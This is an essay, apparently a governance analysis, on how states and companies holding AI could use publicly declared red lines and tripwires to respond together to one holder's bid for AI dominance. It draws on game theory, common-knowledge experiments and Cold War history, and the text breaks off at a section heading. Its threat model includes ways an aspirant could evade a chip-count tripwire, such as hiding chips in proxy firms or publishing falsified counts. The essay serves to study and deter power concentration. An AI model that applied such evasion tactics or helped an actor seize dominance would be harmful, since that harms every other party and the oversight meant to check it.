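# Predeclared Red Lines and Public Tripwires for a Joint Response to a Bid for AI Dominance

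## The problem and the parts of a tripwire

In AI governance, a tripwire is an observable event that several parties agree in advance to treat as the signal for a response. A tripwire could be used to stop a bid for dominance. Suppose that many states, companies and institutions ("holders") control advanced AI systems, and that one of them, the aspirant, seems to be using its systems to put itself permanently above the rest. No other holder can stop it alone. Enough of them together could, but each hesitates because, if the others don't join, it will have made a powerful enemy without stopping the aspirant. Publicly declaring a tripwire beforehand might get them to act together.

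This version of the problem concerns the ambitions of those who own AI systems. It assumes that the systems do what their owners ask, and sets aside the danger of one escaping human control. The owners might seek a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. This is hard to achieve because the winner would have to meet a set of demanding technical conditions to push the harm it expects from a retaliatory attack below the level it finds unacceptable. But rivals do not have to be sure that a bid will succeed before they fear for their survival, and the same paper warns that this fear alone could tempt them into preventive conflict.

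### The holders in late 2026

The gap between holders is easiest to see by comparing closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These figures depend on release dates. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap grew by a day each day after that.

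Other counts agree roughly. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a ranking for September 1 has four closed models at the top and four open ones directly below them. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, names Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Meta among the makers of open-weight models, and their customers swell the number of holders further, since a ministry or a bank that downloads Kimi has a model only about three months behind the best on sale. (Running it on a large scale is another matter, and takes a great many chips.)

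Some of these holders matter more than others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a different aim, treats the United States and China as the primary actors whose participation any AI agreement needs, and makes them the first members of its governing council. A joint response could probably do without most of the companies on Lambert's list, but it seems unlikely to work against a large aspirant if both of those governments stayed out.

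A gap of three or four months is not very reassuring, for two reasons. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and an aspirant has good reason to keep its best system private. A short lead may also matter more than it appears to. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI systems that do AI research by themselves, where even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, a holder that reached this stage three months before its rivals would make thirty months of progress, at the old pace, before they reached it too.

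### What a joint response could consist of

The mildest measures are refusals to do business with the aspirant. Chip makers can stop deliveries, cloud companies can close accounts, and banks and investors can withhold money. Governments can add trade sanctions. More severe measures are attacks on the AI project itself, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists as covert sabotage, overt cyberattack and kinetic attack, meaning physical force.

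Refusing to do business with the aspirant is the response that depends most on others joining in. If nine cloud providers close the aspirant's accounts and a tenth does not, the aspirant can take its business to the tenth and loses little. Sabotage is different, because one capable state could do it alone. Hendrycks and colleagues base the deterrence part of their strategy on that possibility. They describe a standoff, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which any power that grabs for dominance expects its rivals to disable the attempt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that something like this may be the default if sabotage is easy enough. Where that holds, the problem of assembling a coalition largely goes away, and so does much of the need for a tripwire.

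It may not hold for long, though. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone and be dangerously unstable. A state acting alone may also act on a mistake, such as a false belief that a rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data center. And many of the holders are companies, which have no missiles. The case for a joint response is strongest where no single holder can stop the aspirant, or where none dares to.

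### Why the others may not act

*Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) distinguishes two reasons a group can fail to act. In a coordination problem, each member wants to take part if enough others do. In a free-rider problem, each member would rather leave the work to the others, no matter how many others take part.

A simple calculation shows which of these a tripwire can help with. Suppose a holder that joins the response ends up better off by B than if it had stayed out when the response succeeds, and worse off by C when it fails. If p is the chance that enough others join, then joining is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, that is, when p is above C/(B + C). If C is three times B, a holder needs to be more than 75 percent confident that enough others will join. A public trigger can raise that confidence, but it won't bring in a chip maker whose B is negative because it would rather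 keep selling while its competitors abstain. Only penalties or payments will, since they change B itself. Even then the coordination problem returns, because, as Chwe notes, people usually want to join in punishing a free rider only if others join too.

So for a holder with something to gain from a successful response, the decision to join depends on what it believes about the others, who are in the same position. Suppose a landlord will give way if all ten tenants withhold the rent on Friday, but will evict any smaller group. Each tenant privately receives the same letter proposing a rent strike. They all now know the plan, but none knows whether the neighbors got the letter, and a tenant who guesses that they did must still wonder whether they have guessed the same about her. Most will pay the rent. If somebody instead reads the letter aloud with all ten in the room, each tenant hears it,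 sees the other nine hear it, and sees that the nine can see her. Everyone then knows the plan, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

That second condition is common knowledge. The private letters created only what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls mutual knowledge, where each person knows the fact but may know nothing about what anyone else knows. The encyclopedia's example shows that announcing a fact can matter even when everyone already knows it. Two people at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces, known that the cook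 meant her, and wiped her face. Each concludes that her own face must be messy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring.

Governments know this and exploit it. When Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise the price of bread in Egypt in 1977, major riots followed. Chwe recounts that the government later made the loaves gradually smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaves had shrunk, but they couldn't tell how many others had noticed too. Similarly, when an aspirant grows a little every month, each rival may notice the growth without knowing how many others have.

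Experiments support the distinction between private and public news. The psychologist Steven Pinker and colleagues asked people to imagine being bakers, who could make dinner rolls for a small, sure profit or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. According to the Association for Psychological Science article *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, about 10 percent took the risk when a messenger had told only them that day's hot dog price. Just under half did when the butcher had also heard the price but one of the two lacked some of the other's information. About 90 percent did when a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

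De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, studied the reasoning behind such choices. They showed people videos of two security guards who see a coffee spill, either in full view of each other or each from a hiding place, and asked whether it was justified to say that the guards knew about each other's knowledge eighteen layers deep. Agreement was 89.5 percent when the guards were in full view and 17.5 percent when they were hidden. An earlier version with written stories found a weaker contrast, with 63.3 percent agreeing for public events and 23.3 percent when one character had learned of the event without the other knowing. Participants in these studies judged imaginary scenes with little at stake, so the percentages will not carry over to governments, though the ordering probably will.

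A sizable minority also answered wrongly, inferring common knowledge where there was none. A government could make the same mistake by assuming that all its allies regard its own intelligence about an aspirant as settled. Private diplomacy brings allies closer to common knowledge but does not produce it. De Freitas and colleagues recall the old puzzle of two generals who win only if both attack. Each message between them needs a confirmation, which needs its own confirmation, so no finite number of messages produces common knowledge.

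### Focal points

Even if it is common knowledge that an aspirant is gaining ground, the others still have to settle on a moment to act, and each may have a different one in mind. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, studied this kind of choice by giving puzzles to an informal sample of people. In the most famous one, you have to meet somebody in New York City, but you haven't agreed on a place and can't communicate, and the other person has the same instructions. An absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and when the puzzle also left the hour open, virtually everyone chose noon.

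Grand Central works as an answer only because each person expects the other to expect it. Schelling called such an option a focal point. Which options are focal depends on what the people choosing have in common. In a 2005 interview with Region Focus, Schelling explained that many of the respondents had been Yale students in the 1950s, when most men and women in New England went to separate colleges and couples needed somewhere to meet for a date. An American company and a Chinese ministry have less shared history to draw on.

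A focal point also has to be the only one of its kind. Schelling gave people who had to find each other a map with one house and many crossroads. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads went to four different ones. Five plausible danger signs in an aspirant's behavior could likewise leave each of the other holders waiting for a different sign.

### Red lines, thresholds and tripwires

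People use "red line", "threshold" and "tripwire" loosely in public debate. A red line is an act or level that parties have declared in advance they will not accept. A threshold is a measured level at which a rule or response begins. It need not carry a threat. For example, a developer that passes a set amount of compute, the processing used to train or run an AI system, might only have to file a report. A tripwire is an observable event that the parties have agreed will set off a response. The same level can be all three if the parties measure it, forbid reaching it and promise to act if someone does.

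Most discussion of red lines in AI policy concerns dangers other than one holder's bid to dominate the others. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign, reports agreement in its workshops on six areas, which do not include such a bid. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists them as mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities and lethal autonomous weapons.

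The history of the word tripwire is slightly misleading. In Cold War strategy, a tripwire force was a body of troops too small to stop an attack or even slow it much. The standard example is West Berlin, where Schelling counted 7,000 American soldiers and 12,000 Allied troops in all, and asked what they could do against the Red Army. He answered, "Bluntly, they can die," and their deaths would force Washington to respond. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) quotes this passage and a 1961 remark by the strategist Glenn Snyder that a tripwire's purpose was to implicate the nuclear powers by something stronger than a treaty, and that nobody needed one to learn that the Soviets had crossed the border.

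A compute or market-share limit serves to alert everyone that something has happened, which the Berlin garrison did not need to do. But nobody dies when an aspirant crosses the limit, and deaths were what was supposed to bind the United States to respond in Berlin. Even the troop tripwire may have bound less than its admirers thought. Archives opened since the Cold War suggest that Moscow had no plan to invade West Berlin, so the garrison had no attack to deter. In South Korea, a small American force failed to prevent the North's invasion in 1950.

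### Four parts and three ways to fail

Suppose that a dozen governments agree that no holder may control more than a stated share of the world's advanced AI chips. That share is the line. The next part is the measurement, a count of chips frequent and accurate enough to show whether anyone has crossed the line. It requires governments to let outsiders see things they would rather hide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites nuclear treaties as a precedent, since they relied both on each side's own means of observation and on shared inspection. Then comes the declaration, in which a body that the parties recognize states publicly that a named holder is over the line. Without it, governments would only raise the matter separately and in private. The last part is the response, which is what each government has promised to do and how soon.

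An aspirant can defeat such an arrangement by keeping its chip count just under the limit, or by spreading the surplus among firms that it controls but does not own on paper. It can then get its advantage from something the agreement does not count.

It can also dispute the line itself, arguing that chips it rents out to customers should not count, or that the limit dates from a time when everyone had fewer chips. The parties can also leave themselves leeway when they draw the line. *The Truth About Tripwires* notes that the United States deliberately wrote loopholes into its alliance treaties after 1945, including each signatory's right to decide what level of help was appropriate.

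The aspirant may also cross the line and meet no response. France abandoned its ally Czechoslovakia in 1938. Speed makes this failure more likely. An attacker that takes territory before reinforcements arrive may find it easier to defend than it was to seize, so responding becomes harder just when a response is due. An aspirant whose AI systems speed up its own research could likewise gain from every week the other holders spend conferring.

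## How a line agreed in advance lets many parties act together

Political scientists have studied this problem between rulers and subjects, because a ruler is usually stronger than any one group of subjects but weaker than all of them together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, asked why some rulers respect their subjects' rights when no higher authority can force them to. He argued that a ruler stays within a limit if he expects his subjects to resist together once he oversteps it. The limit is then self-enforcing, meaning the ruler obeys it out of self-interest. Getting the subjects to resist together is harder than organizing the rent strike described earlier, though, because a ruler can pay some of them to stay out.

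### A ruler and two groups

Weingast's game has a ruler and two groups, A and B, and the ruler needs the support of at least one of them. The ruler moves first and can leave both groups alone, take from both, or take from one and share some of the proceeds with the other. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. A group that resists always gives up something, and resistance works only if both groups resist. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) turned the game into a laboratory experiment with the payoffs below. Each cell lists the payoffs of the ruler, A and B, in that order.

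| The ruler's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both alone | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Take from both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Take from A, share with B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

When the ruler takes from a group, the group loses 6 but he gains only 3, because half of what he takes is wasted. When he takes from A alone, he gives 1 of his 3 to B.

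If he takes from both, A and B face a coordination problem. Let q be the probability A assigns to B resisting. A gets 7q + 1(1 − q) on average by resisting and 2 by giving in, so A should resist whenever q is above one sixth, even if it thinks B probably won't.

If the ruler takes from A and shares with B, trust no longer helps. B gets 9 by giving in, whatever A does, and only 8 or 7 by resisting. A can work this out, and it gives in too, because resisting alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 1. If the game is played once by players who care only about their own payoffs, it has three equilibria, meaning sets of choices where no player can do better by changing only its own choice. In these, the ruler takes from A, from B, or from both, and nobody resists. Leaving both groups alone is not an equilibrium, even though it gives the three players the largest total payoff (22, against 19 when the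 ruler takes from one group and 16 when he takes from both).

B has a reason to help A if the three play repeatedly. In the arrangement Weingast studied, each group resists every taking as long as the other has always done the same. If either ever gives in, both stop resisting for good, and the ruler takes from both from then on. Suppose the ruler takes from A today. If B gives in, it gets 9 today and 2 in every later period. If B resists, it gets 7 today and 8 in every later period, because the ruler learns to leave both groups alone. Resisting therefore gives B 2 less now and 6 more in each later period. If B values each period at δ times the one before, those later gains are worth 6δ/(1 − δ) today. That is more than 2 when δ is above one quarter, so B has reason to resist even if it is fairly impatient.

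The repeated game also has bad equilibria. The ruler can take from A in every period while B never helps and A, knowing this, never resists. The game's payoffs are the same in the good and bad equilibria, and only the groups' expectations of each other differ. The groups may also disagree about what counts as a taking, since a tax that looks like robbery to A may look like ordinary government to B. A pact addresses both problems by listing the acts that both groups will resist, including acts that hurt only one of them. B then knows when A expects help and what B will lose by withholding it.

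Weingast's main case is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s the Crown moved against one party, the Whigs, with the support of the other, the Tories. James II then turned on the Tories too, and leading men of both parties backed the invasion that removed him in 1688. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things a king could not do without Parliament's consent, such as suspending laws or raising taxes. The two parties agreed on the list only after the Crown had moved against each of them. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, notes that constitutions often come out of crises, which suggests that a line may be hard to settle while relations are calm.

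An aspirant can play the ruler's part by selling its best models cheaply to one government while cutting off another. The favored government gains at first, as B does, but an aspirant that gets permanently ahead will no longer need that government's support. If the favored government foresees this, it should resist even without any threat from the victim, since accepting would bring one good period at 9 followed by a long run of bad ones at 2. If it expects to remain a favored partner at 9 forever, it will take the deal. Much therefore depends on whether the parties have agreed beforehand that crossing the line threatens all of them, including those that profit at first.

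Cason and Mui add a possibility that Weingast left out, which is that the ruler remembers who did what. He can take from A, and if B resists, make B the next victim and share the proceeds with A. B then has to consider whether A would resist on B's behalf. In Cason and Mui's model, some players care only about their own payoffs, while others dislike the ruler's gains enough to give up something to stop him. Even if B is one of these public-spirited players, it will resist only if it is patient and thinks A is probably public-spirited too.

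### Elections as the signal to resist

Everyone in Weingast's game can see what the ruler has taken. Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, studied citizens who can't see this. They can unseat a ruler only if enough of them rebel, but each judges him by private evidence, such as whether their own family is better off. A farmer who has had a bad year doesn't know whether the government stole the money or the rains failed, or how the rest of the country did. A working version of the paper adds that when such evidence is noisy, citizens can keep a ruler honest only if wasteful rebellions sometimes break out.

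Elections offer a way around this. Everyone knows the date of the vote and the rules for holding it, so if the ruler cancels it or rigs it blatantly, all the citizens find out together, and each knows that the others have found out. The vote also combines what citizens know separately. The farmer's bad year affects one vote, and a million votes based on such experiences are better evidence about the government than any one harvest. Citizens can then rebel only when a ruler loses and refuses to leave, rather than after a bad year.

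An agreement on AI could set fixed dates in advance, as an electoral calendar does. If every large holder of chips had to publish an audited count on March 1, everyone would see if a count was missing, and nobody would have to prove what was happening inside the data centers. The signal would be weaker if a holder published a slightly falsified count. Fearon's mechanism has the same weakness, because citizens have only their private suspicions when a ruler rigs an election subtly.

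An agreed line helps governments act together less well if each measures it separately. Suppose they agree on a limit of 30 percent of the world's advanced chips, but each makes its own secret estimate of the aspirant's share, which can be off by three points either way. A government whose estimate is 31 percent cannot tell whether its neighbor's is 29 or 33, so it doesn't know whether the others think the aspirant has crossed the line. A single published count would serve all of them better, even if it were no more accurate than their own estimates.

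### A crowd with one person missing

Could the response build up without any signal, with each holder joining once it had seen enough others join? It could, but Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how fragile such a process is. In his model each person acts once a certain number of others have acted. That number marks the point where the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for that particular person. (Granovetter called it the person's threshold, which has nothing to do with thresholds of compute or capability.)

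In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, one will riot whatever the others do. Another will riot after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to a person who needs to see 99. When the first person breaks a window, the second joins in. The third then sees two rioters and joins too, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

Suppose the person who needed to see one rioter now needs to see two. The same troublemaker breaks the same window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody else joins. The average number of rioters people need to see has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, yet the riot has shrunk from 100 people to one. A reporter in the square would probably conclude that the crowd was peaceful.

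A boycott of an aspirant could stall in the same way. Suppose one government stops its chip sales. A second would follow if it saw two others do so, but it has seen only one. The rest are waiting too, and the aspirant may conclude that hardly anyone objects.

If all the holders see the trigger at the same time, they do not need to wait for one another. A government that wants two others beside it can rely on those it expects to act, instead of waiting for two to act first. When all ten holders expect all ten to respond, each has enough partners from the start, and a gap in the sequence does no harm. No government has to spend weeks as the aspirant's only open opponent.

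But if all ten holders expect the others to stay out, that belief is just as self-fulfilling, because only a holder willing to act alone will move. They cannot learn from the crossing itself whether the others will join. A prior agreement can lead them to expect that the others will, if they believe in it. The agreement will not bring in a holder that would stay out even if all the others joined.

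### When joining pays

That last sort of holder may be common. To see why, suppose there are ten holders, and at least six must join for the response to succeed. Joining lowers a holder's payoff by 2 whether or not the response works, and success raises it by 5. Each holder thinks each of the others has a 0.6 probability of joining, independently of the rest.

If a holder joins, the response succeeds when at least five of the other nine also join, which has a probability of 0.73. If only those who join share in the benefit, joining brings an expected benefit of 0.73 × 5, or about 3.67, at a cost of 2, so the holder joins. It would join as long as the chance of success was above 2/5, which is the threshold C/(B + C) from the previous section with B = 3 and C = 2.

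Now suppose that everyone benefits from success, including those who stayed out. If six or more of the others join, the holder gets the 5 anyway, and if four or fewer join, it gets nothing either way. Joining makes a difference only when exactly five others join, making the holder the sixth. The probability of that is 0.25, so joining is worth 0.25 × 5, or about 1.25. That is less than 2, so the holder stays out, and the other nine can all do the same calculation.

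The next table shows what happens as the holders become more confident in one another.

| Chance that each other holder joins | Chance that at least five do | Net gain from joining if only joiners benefit | Chance that exactly five do | Net gain from joining if everyone benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.27 | −0.67 | 0.17 | −1.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | +1.67 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | +3.00 | 0.007 | −1.96 |

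A credible line raises the holders' confidence that the others will act, which moves them down this table. When only joiners benefit, that confidence overcomes their mistrust and turns an expected loss into a comfortable gain. When everyone benefits whether or not they join, no level of confidence makes joining worthwhile, because a holder's chance of being the sixth to join never rises above about 0.26. A selfish holder who is nearly certain that the others will act has almost no reason to act itself.

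Most of the benefit from stopping an aspirant would go to everyone, so a country that sat out the boycott would escape domination along with the countries that took part. Discouraging this free riding requires rewards or penalties. One reward could be for the participating countries to give only each other access to their models.

An agreement could also make each member indispensable. Suppose six holders form the pact and everybody knows the other four will do nothing. If one of the six drops out, the response fails, so none of them can leave the work to the rest. Each will join if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that the other five will all keep their word, which means each of the five must be at least 83 percent reliable. But the aspirant can defeat such a pact by buying off only one member, which is Weingast's problem again with six groups instead of two. Spare members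 would protect the pact against bribery but bring back some of the free riding, and no choice of numbers removes both dangers when the benefit goes to everyone.

The example treats the holders' decisions as independent, but allies tend to move together. In the extreme case, where the other nine either all join or all stay out, a holder has no chance of being the sixth, and free riding is at its worst.

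### How much certainty is enough

The holders will never have common knowledge in the strict sense. An official may be asleep when the announcement comes, or may doubt whether another government took it seriously. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) defines a weaker condition called common p-belief. An event is common p-belief when everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. If p is 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

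Nobody has to check the endless list if, whenever an event happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. Suppose the two generals from the previous section, who win only if both attack, listen for a public broadcast that each misses 5 percent of the time, independently of the other. Whenever both hear it, each is certain that he heard it and 95 percent sure that the other did, so it is common 0.95-belief that both heard it.

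Now suppose the generals send messengers instead. Every message calls for a confirmation, and 5 percent of messages are lost. One general always ends up having sent the last message without getting a reply. There was a 5 percent chance that his message would be lost, and a 4.75 percent chance that it would arrive but the reply would be lost. He can therefore be only about 49 percent sure that the other general got it, no matter how many earlier messages were confirmed.

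In the previous section's example, a holder loses three times as much from failure as it gains from success, so it needs to be more than 75 percent confident that enough others will join. The broadcast gives the generals that much confidence, while the messengers do not, even though both methods fail equally often. This is a good reason to declare a crossing in public even when every government has already heard about it through its own channels.

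Full agreement is harder to reach among more holders, because each can be less sure that all the others noticed an announcement. If ten holders each have a 95 percent chance of noticing it, one that does can be only 63 percent sure that all nine of the others did. That is still above the 40 percent needed in the ten-holder example, where the response needed only five of the nine. But these figures cover only whether holders notice the announcement, and each must also believe that the others will act on it.

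Ordinary people seem to treat a public event in roughly this way. De Freitas and colleagues, who count a credible common belief as common knowledge, also asked participants how certain they were that story characters knew about each other's knowledge. After a public event, participants were on average 87.7 percent certain that the characters knew of the event, 76.2 percent certain of two layers of belief about belief, and 72.5 percent certain of six. Their certainty dropped when they began to think about other minds, then fell only slightly as more layers were added. If they had been working through the layers one by one, it would probably have fallen much faster.

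### Resistance in the laboratory

*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with bakers and butchers that tests mistrust alone, since both tradesmen gained if they coordinated. In two versions, both men knew the price but did not have common knowledge of it. As APS describes them, in one the butcher didn't know that the baker had heard the price; in the other the messenger told the butcher that he would tell the baker too, but the butcher didn't know that the baker would learn of this. Participants took the risk of coordinating far less often in these versions than after the loudspeaker announcement, so Thomas and colleagues concluded that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category, not just as more shared knowledge.

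De Freitas and colleagues describe similar results from studies in which people imagined they were hunters who could catch large game together or small game alone. More of them chose to hunt together when they learned of the large animal from a public smoke signal than when they learned of it through a series of one-way messages.

In *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, Cason and Mui (2007) had participants play Weingast's game to study what happens when one party does better by staying out. The two groups, called responders, could exchange nonbinding messages about whether they meant to resist. Standard theory predicts that a favored player who cares only about money will ignore such messages. Yet the share of cases in which the leader left both responders alone rose from 7 percent without messages to between 25 and 37 percent with them, depending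 on whether the responders wrote before or after the leader's decision. When leaders could read the messages, responders changed what they wrote, and leaders used the messages to choose their victims.

The larger experiment, which Cason and Mui described in 2012, added repeated play. It involved 378 students in 42 sessions at two universities, one in the United States and one in Australia. Each student typically earned a few dozen dollars. The instructions did not mention rulers or victims. "Person 1" chose one of four earnings tables, and the other two then each chose X or Y. In half of the versions, the two responders could first send each other a private X or Y to signal their intentions. Groups of three stayed together for 50 periods, for eight periods, or until an eight-sided die came up 8, which took eight periods on average. For comparison, Cason and Mui used their earlier sessions,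 in which they had reshuffled the groups after every period.

The table shows how often leaders took from at least one responder, leaving out the first 20 periods while people were learning.

| How long a group stayed together | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| One period | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Eight periods | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| A random time, eight periods on average | 87.9% | 53.2% |
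| Fifty periods | 67.4% | 44.3% |

Everyone in a group saw on the screen whether the leader had taken something and from whom, but that alone deterred very few leaders. Cason and Mui (2014), the published version of the study, concludes that repetition alone is also far from sufficient. Private messages helped under every arrangement, and leaders took least often when private messages were combined with a long relationship.

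Results varied widely around these averages, even between sessions with identical rules and payoffs. When messages were allowed and groups lasted fifty periods, leaders took something 10 percent of the time in one session and 94 percent of the time in another. Such variation would be expected in a game with several equilibria, where some groups happen to settle on resistance and others on giving in. With this much variation, six sessions per arrangement give only a rough estimate of what a typical group would do.

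Leaders soon learned to divide the responders. In the first ten periods, some leaders tried to take from both responders, who defeated 69 percent of those attempts by resisting together. After that, in more than 95 percent of all takings, the leader took from only one responder and gave the other a share.

Joint resistance depended mostly on whether the responder who got the share signaled an intention to resist. When that person did not, the two responders resisted together at most 4 percent of the time. When both signaled it, they resisted together 48 to 70 percent of the time. The victim's messages added little information, since everyone already knew that the victim objected. Messages also reduced lone resistance from 28–42 percent of cases to 22–29 percent. In a real pact, the most important promises would likewise come from the holders with the most to gain by selling to the aspirant.

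Favored players who resisted took a risk. Among the eight-period games that Cason and Mui examined in which the leader went on to dominate, there were nine where the favored player had resisted alone in the opening period, and the leader made that player the next victim in eight of them. In 13 others, both responders had resisted, and the leader still turned on the previously favored one in ten. But resistance by favored players was almost the only way to stop a leader. In 30 eight-period games, the leader took something at some point but had stopped by the end, and favored players had resisted in 26 of them.

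To test whether fear of becoming the next victim held people back, Cason and Mui shuffled the two responders' labels every period in some sessions, so the leader could not tell who had resisted before. In those sessions, favored players resisted 30.2 percent of the time instead of 12.8 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent.

This complicates a public pledge. A declared line is meant to let the other holders know who has promised to act, but the aspirant learns this too, and can then threaten the signatories one at a time or offer the best terms to the one whose support matters most. Governments cannot swap labels every period, but they could publish the line and keep some of their detailed preparations private. Cason and Mui did not test that combination, or a written pact that defined a violation in advance. Their responders could state only what they intended to do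 in the current period. If such limited, nonbinding messages made a difference, a detailed agreement might do more.

### When people expect others to turn out

A field experiment in Hong Kong points the other way. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked university students whether they planned to join an upcoming protest against the city's authoritarian drift and how many others they expected to go, rewarding accurate guesses. One day before the protest, they gave a random part of the group truthful information about other students' plans. They then asked again about expected turnout and found out who went.

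The 2017 working paper *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?* reports consistent evidence of strategic substitutes, which means that people do less of something when they expect others to do more of it. Students who learned that more people planned to protest than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, and those who lowered their estimate of the turnout became more likely to go. If protesting were mainly a coordination problem, expecting a higher turnout should have made students more likely to go.

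Similarly, in the right-hand column of the ten-holder table, joining becomes less worthwhile when the chance that each other holder joins rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The Hong Kong result is hard to dismiss as a laboratory quirk, because the students were deciding about a real protest and its risks. It is also consistent with the example of the bakers and butchers, who could profit only by taking part, whereas everyone in Hong Kong would share in whatever the protest achieved, including the students who stayed at home.

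The experiment is a less exact guide to what governments would do. Cantoni and colleagues informed students individually, which changed what each one expected but did not give them an announcement that they all knew the others had heard. The protest also had no known turnout at which it would succeed, and one student more or less would hardly have mattered. By contrast, if either the United States or China stayed out of a boycott of an aspirant's chip supply, that might be enough to ruin it, so neither could assume that its own decision hardly mattered. Small chip-buying countries could reason as the students did, and they are the most likely to respond to a public line by leaving the boycott to others.

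## What makes one line easier to agree on than another

Holders setting up a tripwire could choose a share of the world's chips, an amount of training compute, a test score, a refusal to admit inspectors, or one of many other signs. Some of these would make better focal points than others. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), quoted at length in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), helps explain why by looking at the limits that enemies observe in war.

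### Differences in kind

The armies that fought each other in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas on the battlefield. Their governments had signed a treaty against it in 1925, but Schelling doubted that the treaty explained much, since each side would have dropped it as soon as the other used gas. He thought "no gas" was easier to agree on than other limits because it was unambiguous. The armies might instead have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defense, or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have made more sense or treated the two sides more equally. But each side would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind, and a wrong guess could have ended all restraint.

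The same reasoning applied to nuclear weapons in the Korean War. If using ten is acceptable, it is hard to say why using eleven is not. The United States used none. It also did not bomb across the Yalu River into China, and the other side did not attack American bases in Japan. The Yalu stood out as a line because it was both a river and a national border.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling explained why people can hold their position at such places. A negotiator who has demanded 60 percent and comes down to 50 can stop there, but if he comes down to 49, the other side will expect him to keep sliding. Troops who fall back to a river can likewise make a stand without seeming ready to retreat further. A coalition that lets an aspirant acquire more than 30 percent of the world's chips has no equally good reason to stop it at 31.

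Enemies at war mostly have to settle such limits without talking. Schelling conceded that with enough time and lawyers, negotiators could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere, and holders planning a tripwire do have time and lawyers. Yet he thought that open negotiations drift toward simple terms too. When governments set their contributions to UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, they considered a great variety of formulas and settled on 1 percent of gross national product. (It was also the formula the United States preferred.)

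### How a number compares

Some American AI laws apply once a developer trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This limit is a matter of degree, since a model trained with slightly fewer operations does not differ visibly from one trained with slightly more. The number is round only because people count in operations. Measured in hours on a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that speed in practice, the same limit is about 69 million hours, a figure nobody would choose. The European Union uses 10^25 operations for a similar purpose, so 10^26 is not the only round number already in use.

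An arbitrary line can become an obvious one. Schelling pointed out that lines of latitude are arbitrary but appear on everybody's map, and the 38th parallel became a natural place for the armies in Korea to stop. He also noted that a small nuclear bomb may do no more damage than conventional explosives of equal force, yet everyone treats the two differently. He concluded that such thresholds rest on what people believe and expect each other to believe.

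Such beliefs take time to form. In 1964 President Johnson said that no country had used a nuclear weapon for nineteen years, and Schelling thought that record was part of why countries kept holding back. A compute limit could gain some of that standing if laws, companies and newspapers kept using the same figure, but no government has yet had to hold back or act because of one in a crisis.

A bid for dominance is hard to draw a line around because most of it is a matter of degree. Every large holder has chips, customers and capable models, so a line cannot rule out any of these entirely, as "no gas" does with gas. It could rule out an act, such as turning inspectors away or missing the deadline for an audited chip count. But an aspirant that published honest counts and welcomed every inspector could still acquire half the world's chips, so a line based on an act would also need a numerical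 limit.

### When each holder prefers a different line

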